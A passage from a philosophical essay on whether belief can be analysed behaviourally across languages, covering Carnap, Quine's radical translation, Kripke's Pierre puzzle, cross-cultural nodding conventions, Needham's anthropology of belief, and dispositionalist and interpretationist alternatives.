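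This gives up the behavioural analysis, since assent becomes only evidence of belief. In return, Carnap can allow that a liar has the relation to a sentence she denies, and that a baby or a dog has it without ever having assented to anything. But he doesn't say what *B* is. It could be the relation of believing what the sentence expresses in the language, since that relation obeys all his rules. Contents would then be back in the theory, and sentences would only be a way of referring to them.

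Carnap may not have regarded this as a retreat. Ambrus, in *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei* ("Carnap's physicalist theories of belief"), reports that in 1955 Carnap claimed he had already thought of belief as a theoretical term while writing the 1947 book. Carnap said he had also held then that sentences about stimuli and behaviour alone could not give the term's meaning. If he remembered correctly, he never intended his definition to be a complete reduction, though readers took it as one.

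The idea that belief relates people to sentences outlasted the definition by assent. *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* (1992), for example, defends the view that mental contents are items of a public language. Such theories must be applied carefully to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the signer believes that Rosa believes that the bridge is closed. If we apply Carnap's new formula to Rosa's belief first, the signer has a belief about an English sentence, though she may never have heard of English. Donald Davidson suggested starting with the signer's belief instead. She then has *B* to "Rosa believes that the bridge is closed", and we do not analyse the quoted words further.

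### The linguist without an interpreter

Carnap still needed synonymy, and he thought linguists could investigate it by ordinary empirical methods. *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap 1955) distinguishes the empirical study of natural languages from the study of artificial ones. Carnap imagines two linguists who agree about every animal to which a German called Karl applies the word *Pferd*. One thinks the word means "horse", and the other thinks it means "horse or unicorn". They can't settle this by showing Karl living animals, but they could show him a picture of a unicorn and ask whether the word applies. On this account, a word's meaning for Karl is the condition a thing must satisfy for him to be willing to apply the word to it. This willingness is a disposition, so a behaviourist could hope to compare it with Rosa's or anyone else's.

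Willard Van Orman Quine, a Harvard philosopher who had learned a great deal from Carnap, did not think this would work in general. In *Word and Object* (1960), he describes "radical translation", in which a linguist without an interpreter tries to translate a language nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, a local says *gavagai*, and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test it, he has to say *gavagai* himself in various situations and see whether people agree.

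But he doesn't yet know what agreeing looks like. Gestures are unreliable, since a movement of the head that means "yes" in one country may mean "no" in another. Suppose he usually gets one of two replies, *evet* or *yok*, and suspects they mean "yes" and "no" but can't tell which is which. Quine suggests that he repeat sentences that people have just volunteered. If this mostly gets him *evet*, *evet* is probably "yes". If everything he does afterwards goes badly, he should guess again.

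The test is behavioural, since it uses only sounds and the order in which people make them. But it works only if people generally mean what they have just said, and so agree with it when it is repeated to them. If politeness required people to reject any remark that a guest repeated to them, the linguist would get "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. He might later discover his mistake by noticing that his translations implied that everybody believed absurd things. So from the start he relies on assumptions about belief to decide which sounds count as assent. A behaviourist can reply, as with the list of movements, that this concerns only how someone discovers the facts.

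Once the linguist can recognise assent, Quine argues, he can find out which kinds of sensory stimulation would prompt people to assent to *gavagai* and which would prompt them to dissent. Quine calls this the sentence's stimulus meaning, and it may be the same as that of "there's a rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Each translation therefore predicts assent on exactly the same occasions, so *gavagai* might be a word for any of these.

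Asking more questions would not settle whether *gavagai* means "rabbit" or "attached rabbit part". The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same *gavagai* as that. But he has to ask in the local language, so he needs to know which expression means "the same as". Someone who translates *gavagai* as "attached rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", and the answer "yes" then fits both translations. The answer to each further question can be made to fit in a similar way, by changing the translation of something else. Quine concludes that two manuals for translating the whole language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations.

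Bilingual speakers give the analysis only limited help. A woman who grew up with both languages can translate by comparing her own dispositions in each. But Quine thinks that another bilingual could speak each language exactly as she does and still translate between them differently.

Nobody has written two complete manuals of this kind for any real language, so the claim depends on a general argument that the evidence would fit more than one. Most people find "rabbit" a far better translation than "attached rabbit part", and Quine expected linguists to choose it, but he didn't think it was more correct.

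If Quine is right, "Rosa and the Mandarin speaker have the same belief" is incomplete in much the way that "the station is on the left" is, because it is true according to one translation manual and might be false according to another. This matters least for remarks about things in front of the speaker, such as "there are barriers here", because their stimulus meanings limit how they can be translated fairly well. It matters more for beliefs about prime numbers or subatomic particles, where no particular sight or sound prompts assent. Quine accepted that reports of belief are useful in daily life, and compared making one to acting a part, in which the reporter imagines himself in the believer's state of mind. But he did not think they belonged in a strict description of the world.

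A behaviourist can hardly welcome this conclusion, since the aim was to say what Rosa and the Mandarin speaker share. But the conclusion follows only if dispositions to speak are all that a translation has to capture. Someone who thinks that inner states help to fix what people mean can accept all of Quine's claims about rival manuals and still say that one manual is wrong, even though nobody could discover this by listening. A behaviourist therefore faces a hard choice between making sameness of belief relative to a manual and admitting facts about meaning that go beyond behaviour.

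### Saying the same thing

Davidson had a way of reporting what people say that mentions no language and no content. In *On Saying That* (1968), he takes "Galileo said that the earth moves" to amount to two utterances:

The earth moves. Galileo said that.

Here "that" refers to the reporter's own utterance of "the earth moves". The report is true if something Galileo uttered makes him and the reporter "samesayers", meaning they have said the same thing. It doesn't matter that Galileo spoke Italian. Similarly, an English visitor could report Rosa's answer to her friend by saying "The bridge is closed. Rosa said that."

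This handles the case of Church's reader in Dresden well. The visitor's first sentence isn't in quotation marks, so a translator puts it into German along with the rest, and the reader learns what Rosa said. The reader is then no worse informed than the visitor's English audience, although a strict critic could object that the two reports are not about quite the same thing, because "that" refers to an English utterance in the original and a German one in the translation.

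The idea is harder to apply to belief, because Rosa still believes that the bridge is closed when she hasn't said anything. *Two Concepts of Belief* mentions the natural extension, which is to match the reporter's utterance with a concrete representation in the believer's mind, but doubts that this is an attractive model of belief in general. A behaviourist can't use this model. He would instead have to match the utterance with something Rosa is disposed to say, and then explain what makes two people samesayers.

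One possibility is to use Quine's stimulus meanings, so that Rosa and the visitor say the same thing if the same circumstances would prompt each of them to assent to her own sentence. But this fails to distinguish mathematical truths, as Stalnaker's definition did. A Portuguese mathematician who said that there is no largest prime and a Chinese one who said that two and two make four would count as saying the same thing. Also, people who plainly agreed would assent in different circumstances if they stood at different ends of the town or knew different things about the council's plans.

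The behaviourist might appeal to interpreters instead, and count two people as saying the same thing if a competent interpreter would use one utterance to translate the other. We can observe how interpreters translate, but the test also depends on who counts as competent, and an interpreter is competent if she gets people's meaning right. If the behaviourist instead counts interpreters as competent when other interpreters trust them, the test only describes what the profession agrees on, and the whole profession could be wrong about a word.

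Davidson did not define samesaying in more basic terms. He largely agreed with Quine that more than one scheme of translation could fit the evidence, and his later work on how an interpreter assigns beliefs and meanings together explains how people understand one another rather than listing movements. His account of indirect speech therefore works well for reporting what Rosa said, but it assumes the relation between speakers that the behavioural analysis needed to explain.

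### Pierre in London

The believers discussed so far have each spoken one language, but Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) describes a man who speaks two. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about a city called *Londres*, and says *Londres est jolie*. He later moves to a shabby district of London that he seldom leaves, and picks up English from his neighbours without translating it into French. He sincerely says, "London is not pretty," but still accepts *Londres est jolie*, because he never realises that London is the city he heard about in France.

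Kripke uses two principles that most people rely on every day:

- If a normal speaker of a language sincerely assents, on reflection, to a sentence, then the speaker believes what it expresses.
- If a sentence is true in one language, a correct translation of it is true in another.

Pierre assents to *Londres est jolie*, so we can truly say in French that he believes it, and therefore in English that he believes that London is pretty. He also assents to "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty. He seems to have contradictory beliefs. Yet Pierre may be an excellent logician, and he could not find his mistake by logic alone, because he lacks a piece of geographical information.

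If "Londres" and "London" match in meaning, Carnap's 1947 definition gives the same result, because Pierre responds affirmatively to a sentence that means the same as "London is pretty" and to one that means the same as "London is not pretty." The problem gets worse if belief requires assent in every language the believer speaks. Pierre understands "London is pretty" and refuses to assent to it, so on this version he does not believe that London is pretty. But his French shows that he does, so we contradict ourselves as well as Pierre.

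The example also raises a problem for another way of connecting assent with belief across languages. According to *Two Concepts of Belief*, someone who reports a foreigner's belief may assume that she would accept the report if she knew the reporter's language or had the reporter's translation manual. Rosa probably would accept "the bridge is closed" if she learned English. But Pierre has learned English, and he rejects "London is pretty". A manual that matched *Londres* with "London" would most likely change his mind about the city, so his answer would not show what he had believed before. The paper also distinguishes such reports from reports of what someone "in fact" believes, whether or not she would recognise it, and warns against equating a person's authority over her own beliefs with a disposition to assent.

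Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, accepts that Pierre both believes and disbelieves that London is pretty. He extends the story by having Pierre hear of London under its Italian name, *Londra*, take it for a third city and form no opinion about its looks. On his account, Pierre then believes, disbelieves and suspends judgement about a single content, because he takes it in several different ways and mistakes it for several contents. The puzzle can also arise without translation. In another of Kripke's cases, Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and doesn't realise that they are one person. Kripke was reluctant to conclude that Pierre has contradictory beliefs, and thought that cases like this put the ordinary practice of reporting beliefs under enormous strain.

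One might instead deny that Pierre's words show what he believes. Church had already overruled a person's own testimony in a dispute with the logician Benson Mates. Mates thought that people could doubt whether everyone who believes that something lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days, but that nobody would have such a doubt if "a fortnight" replaced "a period of fourteen days". Church pointed out that German has no single word for a fortnight, so both doubts have the same German translation. He concluded that Mates, "whatever he himself may tell us", did not have one doubt without the other, and must have been doubting something about the English words.

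Tyler Burge objected that anyone who knows English knows the obvious facts linking a phrase to what it applies to, so a doubt about the words becomes a doubt about the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* defends Church by arguing that these links are information about English that a person could lack. But it concedes that Church never explained how someone who understands English could have the doubt about words. In any case, Church's diagnosis is less convincing for Pierre, who is not wondering about vocabulary when he looks at the peeling houses in his street and says that London isn't pretty.

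Ruth Barcan Marcus replied to Kripke in *A Proposed Solution to a Puzzle about Belief* (1981) that sincere assent to a sentence is not enough for belief. She compared belief with knowledge. If I claim to know that the bridge is closed and it turns out to be open, I withdraw the claim and say I only thought I knew. Marcus held that we should likewise withdraw a claim to believe something once we learn that it is impossible. Pierre would sincerely assent to the suggestion that *Londres* and "London" are two different cities. But a city can't be different from itself, so on her view he can't believe this.

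This goes against the way people usually talk, since we say that many mathematicians have believed things that turned out to be impossible. It also doesn't settle Kripke's main question. London could have been pretty or not pretty, so each of Pierre's two answers meets the condition on its own, and only the two together describe something impossible.

In *Some Revisionary Proposals about Belief and Believing* (1990), she holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though a certain state of affairs obtains, given one's needs, desires and circumstances. Assent is only one such action, so a person's other conduct can count against it. This account is better than one based on assent alone, and it also applies to animals. But Pierre's other conduct is as divided as his speech. He might spend his Sundays outside London because he finds it ugly, yet write to his sister in Lyon the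 same week urging her to see *Londres*, thus acting both as though the city is pretty and as though it is not.

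## How belief is expressed and recognised across cultures

People say the same thing in Portuguese, Mandarin and sign languages. A behaviourist might hope that speakers of every language nonetheless share one bodily sign of agreement, such as a nod. Carnap's 1947 definition requires only an affirmative response, and a nod is about the simplest one. Whether people everywhere make the same movement when they agree is an empirical question.

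Cultures can differ in how people show their beliefs, how they talk about believing, and when they say that someone believes something. Only the first difference bears directly on the different-movements objection. A community could have no word for belief, or rarely ascribe beliefs to anyone, and still express beliefs through the same movements as everyone else, such as nodding.

### Nodding and shaking the head

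Russian soldiers who served in Bulgaria in 1877–78, during the war with Turkey, remembered for years that the Bulgarians seemed to have the signs for "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. The linguist Jakobson (1972), in *Motor Signs for 'Yes' and 'No'*, says that the soldiers could pick up the Bulgarian signs without great effort, but that the Bulgarians then couldn't tell whether a particular Russian was using his own signs or theirs.

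Jakobson describes three systems in Europe:

- Most European peoples, including the Russians, the Poles and the French, bend the head forward for "yes" and turn it from side to side for "no".
- Bulgarians, and a few other groups in the Balkans and the Near East, turn the head from side to side for "yes" and throw it back for "no".
- Greeks in Athens, and some southern Italians, bend the head forward for "yes" and throw it back for "no".

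For "yes", Russians move the head forward and then upright again, while for "no", Bulgarians move it back and then upright again. The two signs look alike mainly when people repeat them for emphasis, because the head then swings both ways and only the first movement differs. The Athenians' own signs for "yes" and "no" can look alike for the same reason. According to Jakobson, Athenians distinguish them by the gap between eyebrow and cheekbone, which narrows for "yes" and widens for "no".

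The sideways head movement is a better example for the objection, because it means "no" in Moscow and "yes" in Sofia. Jakobson thinks even these two movements may differ slightly, with "no" usually starting to the left and the Bulgarian "yes" to the right.

He did not think these signs were arbitrary. A nod is a small bow to the other person, and turning the face aside breaks off contact. The Bulgarian "yes" offers the listener's ear, as in the Bulgarian phrase for "I'm all ears". On this account, people who agree move towards the speaker in some sense and people who disagree move away, but the behaviourist can't identify this common element from the movement alone. The same turn of the head counts as withdrawing the face in Moscow and as offering an ear in Sofia, so an observer has to know what it means before choosing between these descriptions.

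Jakobson relied on his own observation and other people's reports and gives no counts, so his article doesn't show how many Bulgarians signalled in this way or how consistently they did it. A nod can also express things other than belief. By Jakobson's account, people bow to a demand or a wish as well as to an opinion, and Rosa nods when a waiter asks whether she would like the bill.

A behaviourist could credit the three neighbours with slightly different beliefs, but a single soldier can express the same belief in different ways. Suppose he believes all week that the road to Plovdiv is clear. On Monday he nods when asked whether it is. By Friday he has learned the local signs, and he answers by turning his head from side to side. His disposition to move has changed, but his belief about the road hasn't.

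### How stable the signs are

Charles Darwin noticed that his babies refused food by drawing their heads away sideways and accepted it by leaning forwards, and he suggested that head-shaking and nodding came from these movements. If he was right, the Bulgarians show that custom can override this origin. Children also learn these signs very early. Andonova and Taylor (2012), in *Nodding in dis/agreement*, cite a study in which 16-month-olds could agree and refuse only by gesture.

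Andonova and Taylor wanted to know whether such an old habit affects people even when they aren't communicating. In an earlier experiment, people agreed more with editorial comments if they moved their heads up and down while listening than if they moved them from side to side. If this happens because nodding means "yes", the effect should be reversed for Bulgarians.

The researchers tested 22 Americans in Boston and 21 Bulgarians in Sofia. Each person followed 28 coloured dots on a screen, one at a time, by moving their head as well as their eyes. The dots moved vertically or horizontally, either quickly or slowly. After each dot, participants rated from 1 to 7 how the colour made them feel, how much they liked it and how bright it was.

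The prediction failed, because the direction of movement did not affect the two groups differently. Speed did, at least for mood and liking. The Bulgarians liked the colours more after slow movements than after fast ones (4.29 against 4.01), while the Americans tended to like them slightly more after fast ones (4.04 against 3.82). Andonova and Taylor report a similar effect of speed on mood, but their printed averages don't quite fit their description. After vertical movements, the Bulgarians' mood ratings were higher for fast dots (4.66) than for slow ones (4.26). The two figures may have been swapped.

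With 43 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about how stable the signs themselves are, because Andonova and Taylor assumed the Bulgarian reversal and did not record how their participants actually signalled "yes". To explain the missing effect, they suggest that Bulgarians often see people nod for "yes" in foreign media, whereas Americans rarely see the reverse. If so, many Bulgarians know both systems. Jakobson reports something similar from southern Italy, where some people use both a head shake and a backward toss of the head for "no", and choose the backward movement when a flat refusal would be rude.

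These gestures are habits that people can mix, borrow and swap, so a nod in Sofia may not mean "no". This does not weaken the objection, which requires only that people who agree can use different gestures.

It would not help the behaviourist much if everyone nodded for "yes". Rosa, who thinks the bridge is closed, would nod if asked whether it was closed, and her neighbour, who thinks it is open, would also nod if asked whether it was open. Only the questions would distinguish their beliefs, and people ask those in different languages.

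### Needham's search for a sign of belief

The anthropologist Rodney Needham drew a much more drastic conclusion from the lack of a common sign. He had lived among the Penan of Borneo and used to say that they believed in a supreme god, until he realised that he had no linguistic evidence for this. E. E. Evans-Pritchard had written a book about the religion of the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of southern Sudan, but noted that their language had no word for "I believe". In *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972), Needham looked at many other languages and found nothing that consistently matched the English word.

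A missing word might only mean that a language has few psychological terms, and languages vary greatly in how many they have. In *Circumstantial Deliveries*, Needham (1982) gives Malay as an example of a language with remarkably few, and says that even related European languages seldom share their usual word for an emotion. He thought either that the words in every language name real inner states, which would make human nature almost endlessly varied, or that all people share some inner states and each tradition has invented others.

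He proposed separating real states from invented ones by looking for bodily signs and characteristic experiences. Fear and sexual arousal pass this test, since they show in the face, the posture and the chemistry of the glands. Deliberate thinking and deciding may pass too, because they have an inner feel and show up in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. He thought belief fails because nothing in the body marks it and no particular experience goes with it, so it "does not constitute a natural resemblance among men". He concluded in the 1972 book that anthropologists should stop using the concept to describe and compare peoples.

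The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann was a student at Cambridge in the 1980s, when her contemporaries were still arguing about belief. In *On Anthropological Findings*, she says that Needham's book "managed to argue that no one believed anything at all". This description is a little unkind, but it conveys how extreme his position was.

Defenders of the different-movements objection agree with Needham that believers have no movement in common, but they don't doubt that people have beliefs. His conclusion that there is no distinct state of belief follows only if every real state of a person has a sign or a feeling of its own. Rosa's knowledge of Portuguese is a counterexample, because it is as real as her fear of dogs but has no facial expression or posture, and doesn't feel like anything while she is asleep or thinking about lunch.

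Needham also had a better idea available in a view he took from Wittgenstein, that a class need not have any one feature common to all its members. Each member has enough of the characteristic features but may lack any one of them. He says in the 1982 book that wishing and marriage both work like this. Belief could too, with assertions, precautions, surprises and silent inferences as its characteristic features. Needham might have answered that such classes are products of a language and lack "the autonomous character of natural facts". That is a fair answer, but it is only a reason to use the word "belief" carefully when describing the Penan, not to abandon it.

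Philosophical critics say that Needham misread Wittgenstein in a more basic way. In his later work Wittgenstein attacked the assumption that a psychological word must get its meaning by naming an inner item, which each person recognises in himself. People learn and apply "believe" in the course of talking and acting together. On the critics' reading, Needham kept the assumption Wittgenstein was attacking, since he looked for the inner item, failed to find it, and inferred that the word had nothing to describe. This seems a strong criticism, because the failure to find an inner experience of believing is evidence against the feeling theory of belief but not against most other theories.

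Streeter (2023), in *‘Belief’ and Anthropology, in Use and in Theory*, argues that anthropologists' criticisms of the concept of belief don't fit the way the discipline has used the words "believe" and "belief". He calls the resulting worries pseudo-problems and traces them partly to the reception of Needham's book.

But *Belief and religious ‘belief’* (2019) uses an approach to belief inspired by Wittgenstein to defend a more moderate version of Needham's thesis. On this approach, it is doubtful that religious practices meet the criteria for ascribing beliefs. A man who leaves rice for the river spirit might have an ordinary belief that the river is high, but his offering would not show that he believes anything about spirits.

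### Lacking the word and lacking the state

One reply to the argument from missing words is that people can have beliefs without having a word for belief. The Nuer have an enormous vocabulary for cattle and, as Needham points out, a comparably rich one for inner states and dispositions. English has no word for most of the kinds of cattle they distinguish, but a cow in Devon may still have one of the patterns they name. Similarly, a herder whose language has no word for belief can take it that there is water at the next well and drive his animals there, which is all that philosophers mean by saying that he believes it.

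Needham could object that anyone can inspect a cow's markings, whereas the comparison assumes there is something in the herder to find. The reply indeed doesn't prove there is. It shows only that the lack of a word isn't evidence either way.

Some linguists have made a related claim, that "know" has an equivalent in every language but "believe" does not. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, had to answer it because they wanted to ask people in 17 languages what somebody believed. They think the linguists demand too exact a match before counting two words as synonyms. For their purposes, the translations that dictionaries and expert translators normally give were enough. This is sensible for a survey, but it doesn't settle what makes a translation correct.

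### Words for believing and thinking

Scholars of religion inherited Needham's problem, and Catherine Bell thinks their own habits make it worse. In *The Chinese believe in spirits*, Bell (2002) observes that scholars readily call a group's conviction about astrological destiny a belief, but call a conviction about the importance of love a value or an attitude. She concludes that belief is "our characterization of the specific illusions of others". If she is right, we can learn something about scholars, as well as the people they describe, from what they call a belief.

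Other anthropologists have said that the idea of religious belief is Western and Christian, and that elsewhere people simply know that there are spirits. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested this by looking at which verbs people choose. Earlier American experiments had found that English speakers tend to say that Zane "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine, but that Nick "thinks" that George Washington was the first president. Van Leeuwen and colleagues repeated the exercise in five countries, using pairs of verbs they chose with help from native speakers and anthropologists.

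In the first study, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. Ten sentences had Christian or Buddhist content. The other 15 concerned matters of fact, such as Brazil being in South America or somebody's father cooking noodles for dinner. In the second study, another 388 people filled the gap with any word they liked.

The third study, with 328 people, was the most carefully designed, because the content of the belief stayed the same while the story changed. Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water cures them and aspirin doesn't. Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the way to cure illness. Both stories end with the same sentence, which says that she "thinks" or "believes" aspirin is not a cure.

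The figures below measure how much more readily people chose the "believe" verb in the religious cases.

| Country | Language | "Think" / "believe" | First study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | *think* / *believe* | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Ghana | Fante | *dwen* / *gye dzi* | 0.09 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Thailand | Thai | *kit* / *chưa* | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| China | Mandarin | *rènwéi* / *xiāngxìn* | 0.19 | 0.11 |
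| Vanuatu | Bislama | *ting* / *bilif* | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The second study showed the same pattern in all five countries, and it was again weakest in Ghana. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the weaker result in Ghana may be an accident of the experiment, or that many Ghanaians hold their religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way.

People did not choose "believe" more often for obscure facts than for famous ones, so they were not using it merely to suggest that someone was unsure. They were not using it to signal their own disagreement either, because the devout Christians in Ghana and Vanuatu chose it even more often for Christian sentences than for Buddhist ones.

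Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that religious and matter-of-fact belief are different attitudes, and that people in many cultures recognise the difference. The results fit this, but they are about word use. Speakers may use "believe" because the topic is churches, as they use "alleged" when the topic is courts, without having a second kind of attitude in mind. The five languages are also not independent cases, because Bislama is a creole based on English and the samples from Ghana and Vanuatu were overwhelmingly Christian. The Thai and Chinese results are therefore the strongest evidence against the claim that the distinction is Western and Christian.

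Later research has developed the idea but has not tested it in more countries. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, ran three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. They contrast Jane, who has studied American politics and expects a Republican to win the next election, with Jack, who expects the same because of his political identity and what the belief signals to his friends. They used three signs to tell which kind of belief participants were ascribing, including the choice between "think" and "believe". They found that people distinguish the two kinds even when the content and the believer's certainty are the same.

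Philosophers would say that Jane, Jack and the three neighbours all have beliefs, though most English speakers would say that Rosa "thinks" the bridge is closed. None of these experiments examined how Terry, Jane or anyone else would express their beliefs. The number of verbs a language has for belief might make no difference to its speakers' movements.

### When people say that somebody believes something

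Rose and colleagues studied how 5,788 people, in 26 samples across 22 countries, responded to a man whose words and conduct conflict. Everyone read about Don, who suffers a brain injury in a car crash. He recovers his speech, intelligence and nearly all his social skills, but tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion.

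About half the story's readers learned that Don now refused to eat with Katherine, go to the cinema with her or share her bed. The rest learned that he still did all these things. The "behavioral circumscription" of the paper's title refers to this mismatch between what Don says and what he does, not to any restriction on his behaviour. Both groups then chose between "Don believes that Katherine is an imposter" and "Don does not believe that Katherine is an imposter".

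After excluding 234 people who had misunderstood the story, Rose and colleagues found that 91% of the remaining participants ascribed the belief to Don when his conduct matched his words, and 80% did when it didn't. This went against several philosophers' prediction that ordinary people would hesitate to call the mismatched case belief. The exceptions were Iran, where readers of the mismatched story split about evenly, and Guangzhou in China, where the majority for belief was too small to rule out chance. The mismatch lowered the share ascribing the belief by 34 percentage points in Guangzhou and by 27 in Mongolia.

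Rose and colleagues propose a universal rule to explain this. People look first for a sincere assertion, and if they find one, they disregard the rest of the person's behaviour. They consult other behaviour only when the person has said nothing or may not have been sincere. The rule could also explain why people trust the conduct of Ryle's skater over his words, if they suspect that he doesn't mean what he says about the ice.

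The rule is too strict, because if people ignored conduct after a sincere assertion, the two versions of the story should have produced the same answers, and in 16 of the 26 samples they did not. Rose and colleagues reply that most of these differences were small, and allow that a minority of people may not follow the rule. Some of that minority may have doubted Don's sincerity. The researchers checked this only informally, by asking 25 English speakers and some of their partners abroad. Don also made an assertion in both versions, so the experiment did not test how people judge what someone believes without one.

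Readers who answered that the man believes a stranger has taken his wife's place may have considered his dinners with her and assumed a motive for them. A man with that belief might go on having dinner with her because he is lonely, or because he is afraid of what she would do if he stopped. As in Chisholm's cases, his behaviour depends on what he wants, and readers aren't told what that is.

The experiment varied Don's conduct, but not the way he expressed his belief in words. Participants read in Bulgarian, Persian or Bengali that he told people about the impostor, so they learned what he asserted but not what sounds he made. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that people show the same belief by different movements.

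Most people in this study ascribed the belief to Don based on what he said, even when his other conduct suggested that he did not hold it. If they were right to do so, what the three neighbours say is more important evidence of their belief than the detour they all make round the bridge. Pointing to the detour is then a less attractive answer to the objection, because each neighbour uses different movements to say the same thing.

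## Wider dispositions, interpretation and inner states as alternatives

Rosa, the Mandarin speaker and the signer express the same belief in three ways, and no description of their movements has explained what they share. Three other accounts of belief each offer a possible answer: a broad pattern of acting, feeling and reasoning; an interpretation that makes sense of each of them; or an inner state with the same content.

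### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's broad dispositionalism starts from stereotypes, by which he means clusters of properties that people tend to associate with something. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist entirely of dispositions. To be hot-tempered is just to fit the stereotype of someone who reacts angrily to small provocations and is slow to cool off after a fight. Schwitzgebel treats belief the same way. To believe that the bridge is closed is to match the stereotype of someone who believes it, closely enough and in the right respects.

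The stereotype covers feeling and reasoning as well as acting, so it includes dispositions to be surprised if a bus comes across and to silently draw conclusions about the bakery on the far bank. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even silent assent to a sentence isn't sufficient, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

The wider list helps with the three mathematicians who believe there is no largest prime. They may share no nonverbal action, but each would be surprised if a journal announced the largest prime, and each would look for the mistake. But adding feelings to the list does not by itself answer the different-movements objection. Rosa might be surprised by the bus because it is purple. Her surprise counts towards her belief about the bridge only if she is surprised *that something is crossing*, which describes the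 feeling by its content.

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes openly mention content. His Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge, is disposed to assent to utterances that *mean* that there is beer in it, if he understands the language. The three neighbours likewise share a disposition to assent to utterances that mean that the bridge is closed, in languages they understand. A strict behaviourist can't use this description, but Schwitzgebel can, because he isn't attempting a reduction. He wants to say when it is right to describe someone as believing something, and he points out that mentioning other beliefs in doing so is circular only for a reductionist.

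So the objection does not refute his account. The neighbours believe the same thing because they match the same stereotype, and since no single disposition is required, they could match it through different dispositions, as two students can pass an examination by answering different questions. But the account explains little about what makes two beliefs the same, because we pick out the stereotype by saying what the neighbours believe.

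### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel's main reason for preferring this account is that many people neither clearly have a belief nor clearly lack it. In his example, Ellen has studied Spanish and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in *a* are feminine, yet she correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. It seems fine to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in an argument about Spanish, but not if we want to know whether she will embarrass herself in conversation.

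Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because his daughter takes drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam does. When Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid, and sees through his denials. She feels quite confident at lunch and quite confident of the opposite at two in the morning, so it would be wrong to describe her as 60% sure. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what she really believes.

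He suggests that Kripke's Pierre may be another such case. Pierre has some central dispositions of a person who believes that London is ugly, such as saying so in English, but he denies it in French because he doesn't know that *Londres* is London. On this view we needn't say either that he has the belief or that he lacks it. That is an advantage, but the view doesn't explain why Pierre's dispositions divide so neatly between the two names.

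### A pattern that an interpreter can find

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is part of the best way to make sense of its behaviour.

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) describes an interpreter in much the same position as Quine's linguist. She notices that Kurt holds the sentence *Es regnet* true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. He holds it true partly because of what it means in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and at first she knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about things like rain, by her own standards, and that his beliefs mostly fit together. This lets her work out what his sentences mean and then recognise when he is wrong.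 Davidson thinks that a creature nobody could interpret as largely rational and largely right would have no beliefs at all, so he regards charity as more than a sensible policy.

The interpreter could treat Rosa and the signer as she treats Kurt. They share a belief if the best interpretation of each attributes to her the belief that the bridge is closed. Davidson agreed with Quine that several interpretations might be equally good, but compared this to measuring in Fahrenheit or Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works well when one interpretation converts neatly into another. It is less reassuring if one interpreter says that a newcomer has a false belief about the bridge and another says that he has a true belief but misuses *fechada*.

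Davidson also held that only creatures with a language have beliefs. He thought that a believer must grasp the difference between being right and being mistaken, and that this requires communication. On this view, the dog that trots beside the signer on the long way round has no belief about the bridge. The comparison of the three neighbours does not require such a severe conclusion.

Dennett counts more things as believers. In *True Believers* (1981) he recommends predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He calls this taking the intentional stance. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer.

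One of Dennett's examples closely resembles the case of the three neighbours. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict people's every movement without thinking about beliefs. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and correctly predict how his fingers will dial and his vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't notice this would have missed a real pattern. The neighbours' answers also form such a pattern, since each friend learns of the closure and can plan another route, even though the sounds and signs vary. Dennett thinks talk of belief is useful partly because movements can vary in this way.

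Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that such a pattern can exist without an interpreter noticing it, because data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every point. But he accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, each predicting well but making different errors, and that there might be no fact about which observer is right. An interpreter therefore has some freedom to choose between good interpretations, but can't make a bad interpretation good by choosing it.

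Interpretationists say that Rosa has certain beliefs because a good interpretation attributes them to her. It remains natural to say the reverse, that an interpretation is good because it gets her beliefs right. Interpretationists also explain her beliefs by mentioning an interpreter, who needs beliefs and meaningful sentences of her own. That needn't be a vicious circle, since we can interpret the interpreter too. But interpretationism then describes how the contents of beliefs and sentences are related across a community, without explaining those contents in terms of anything simpler.

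### Inner states with the same content

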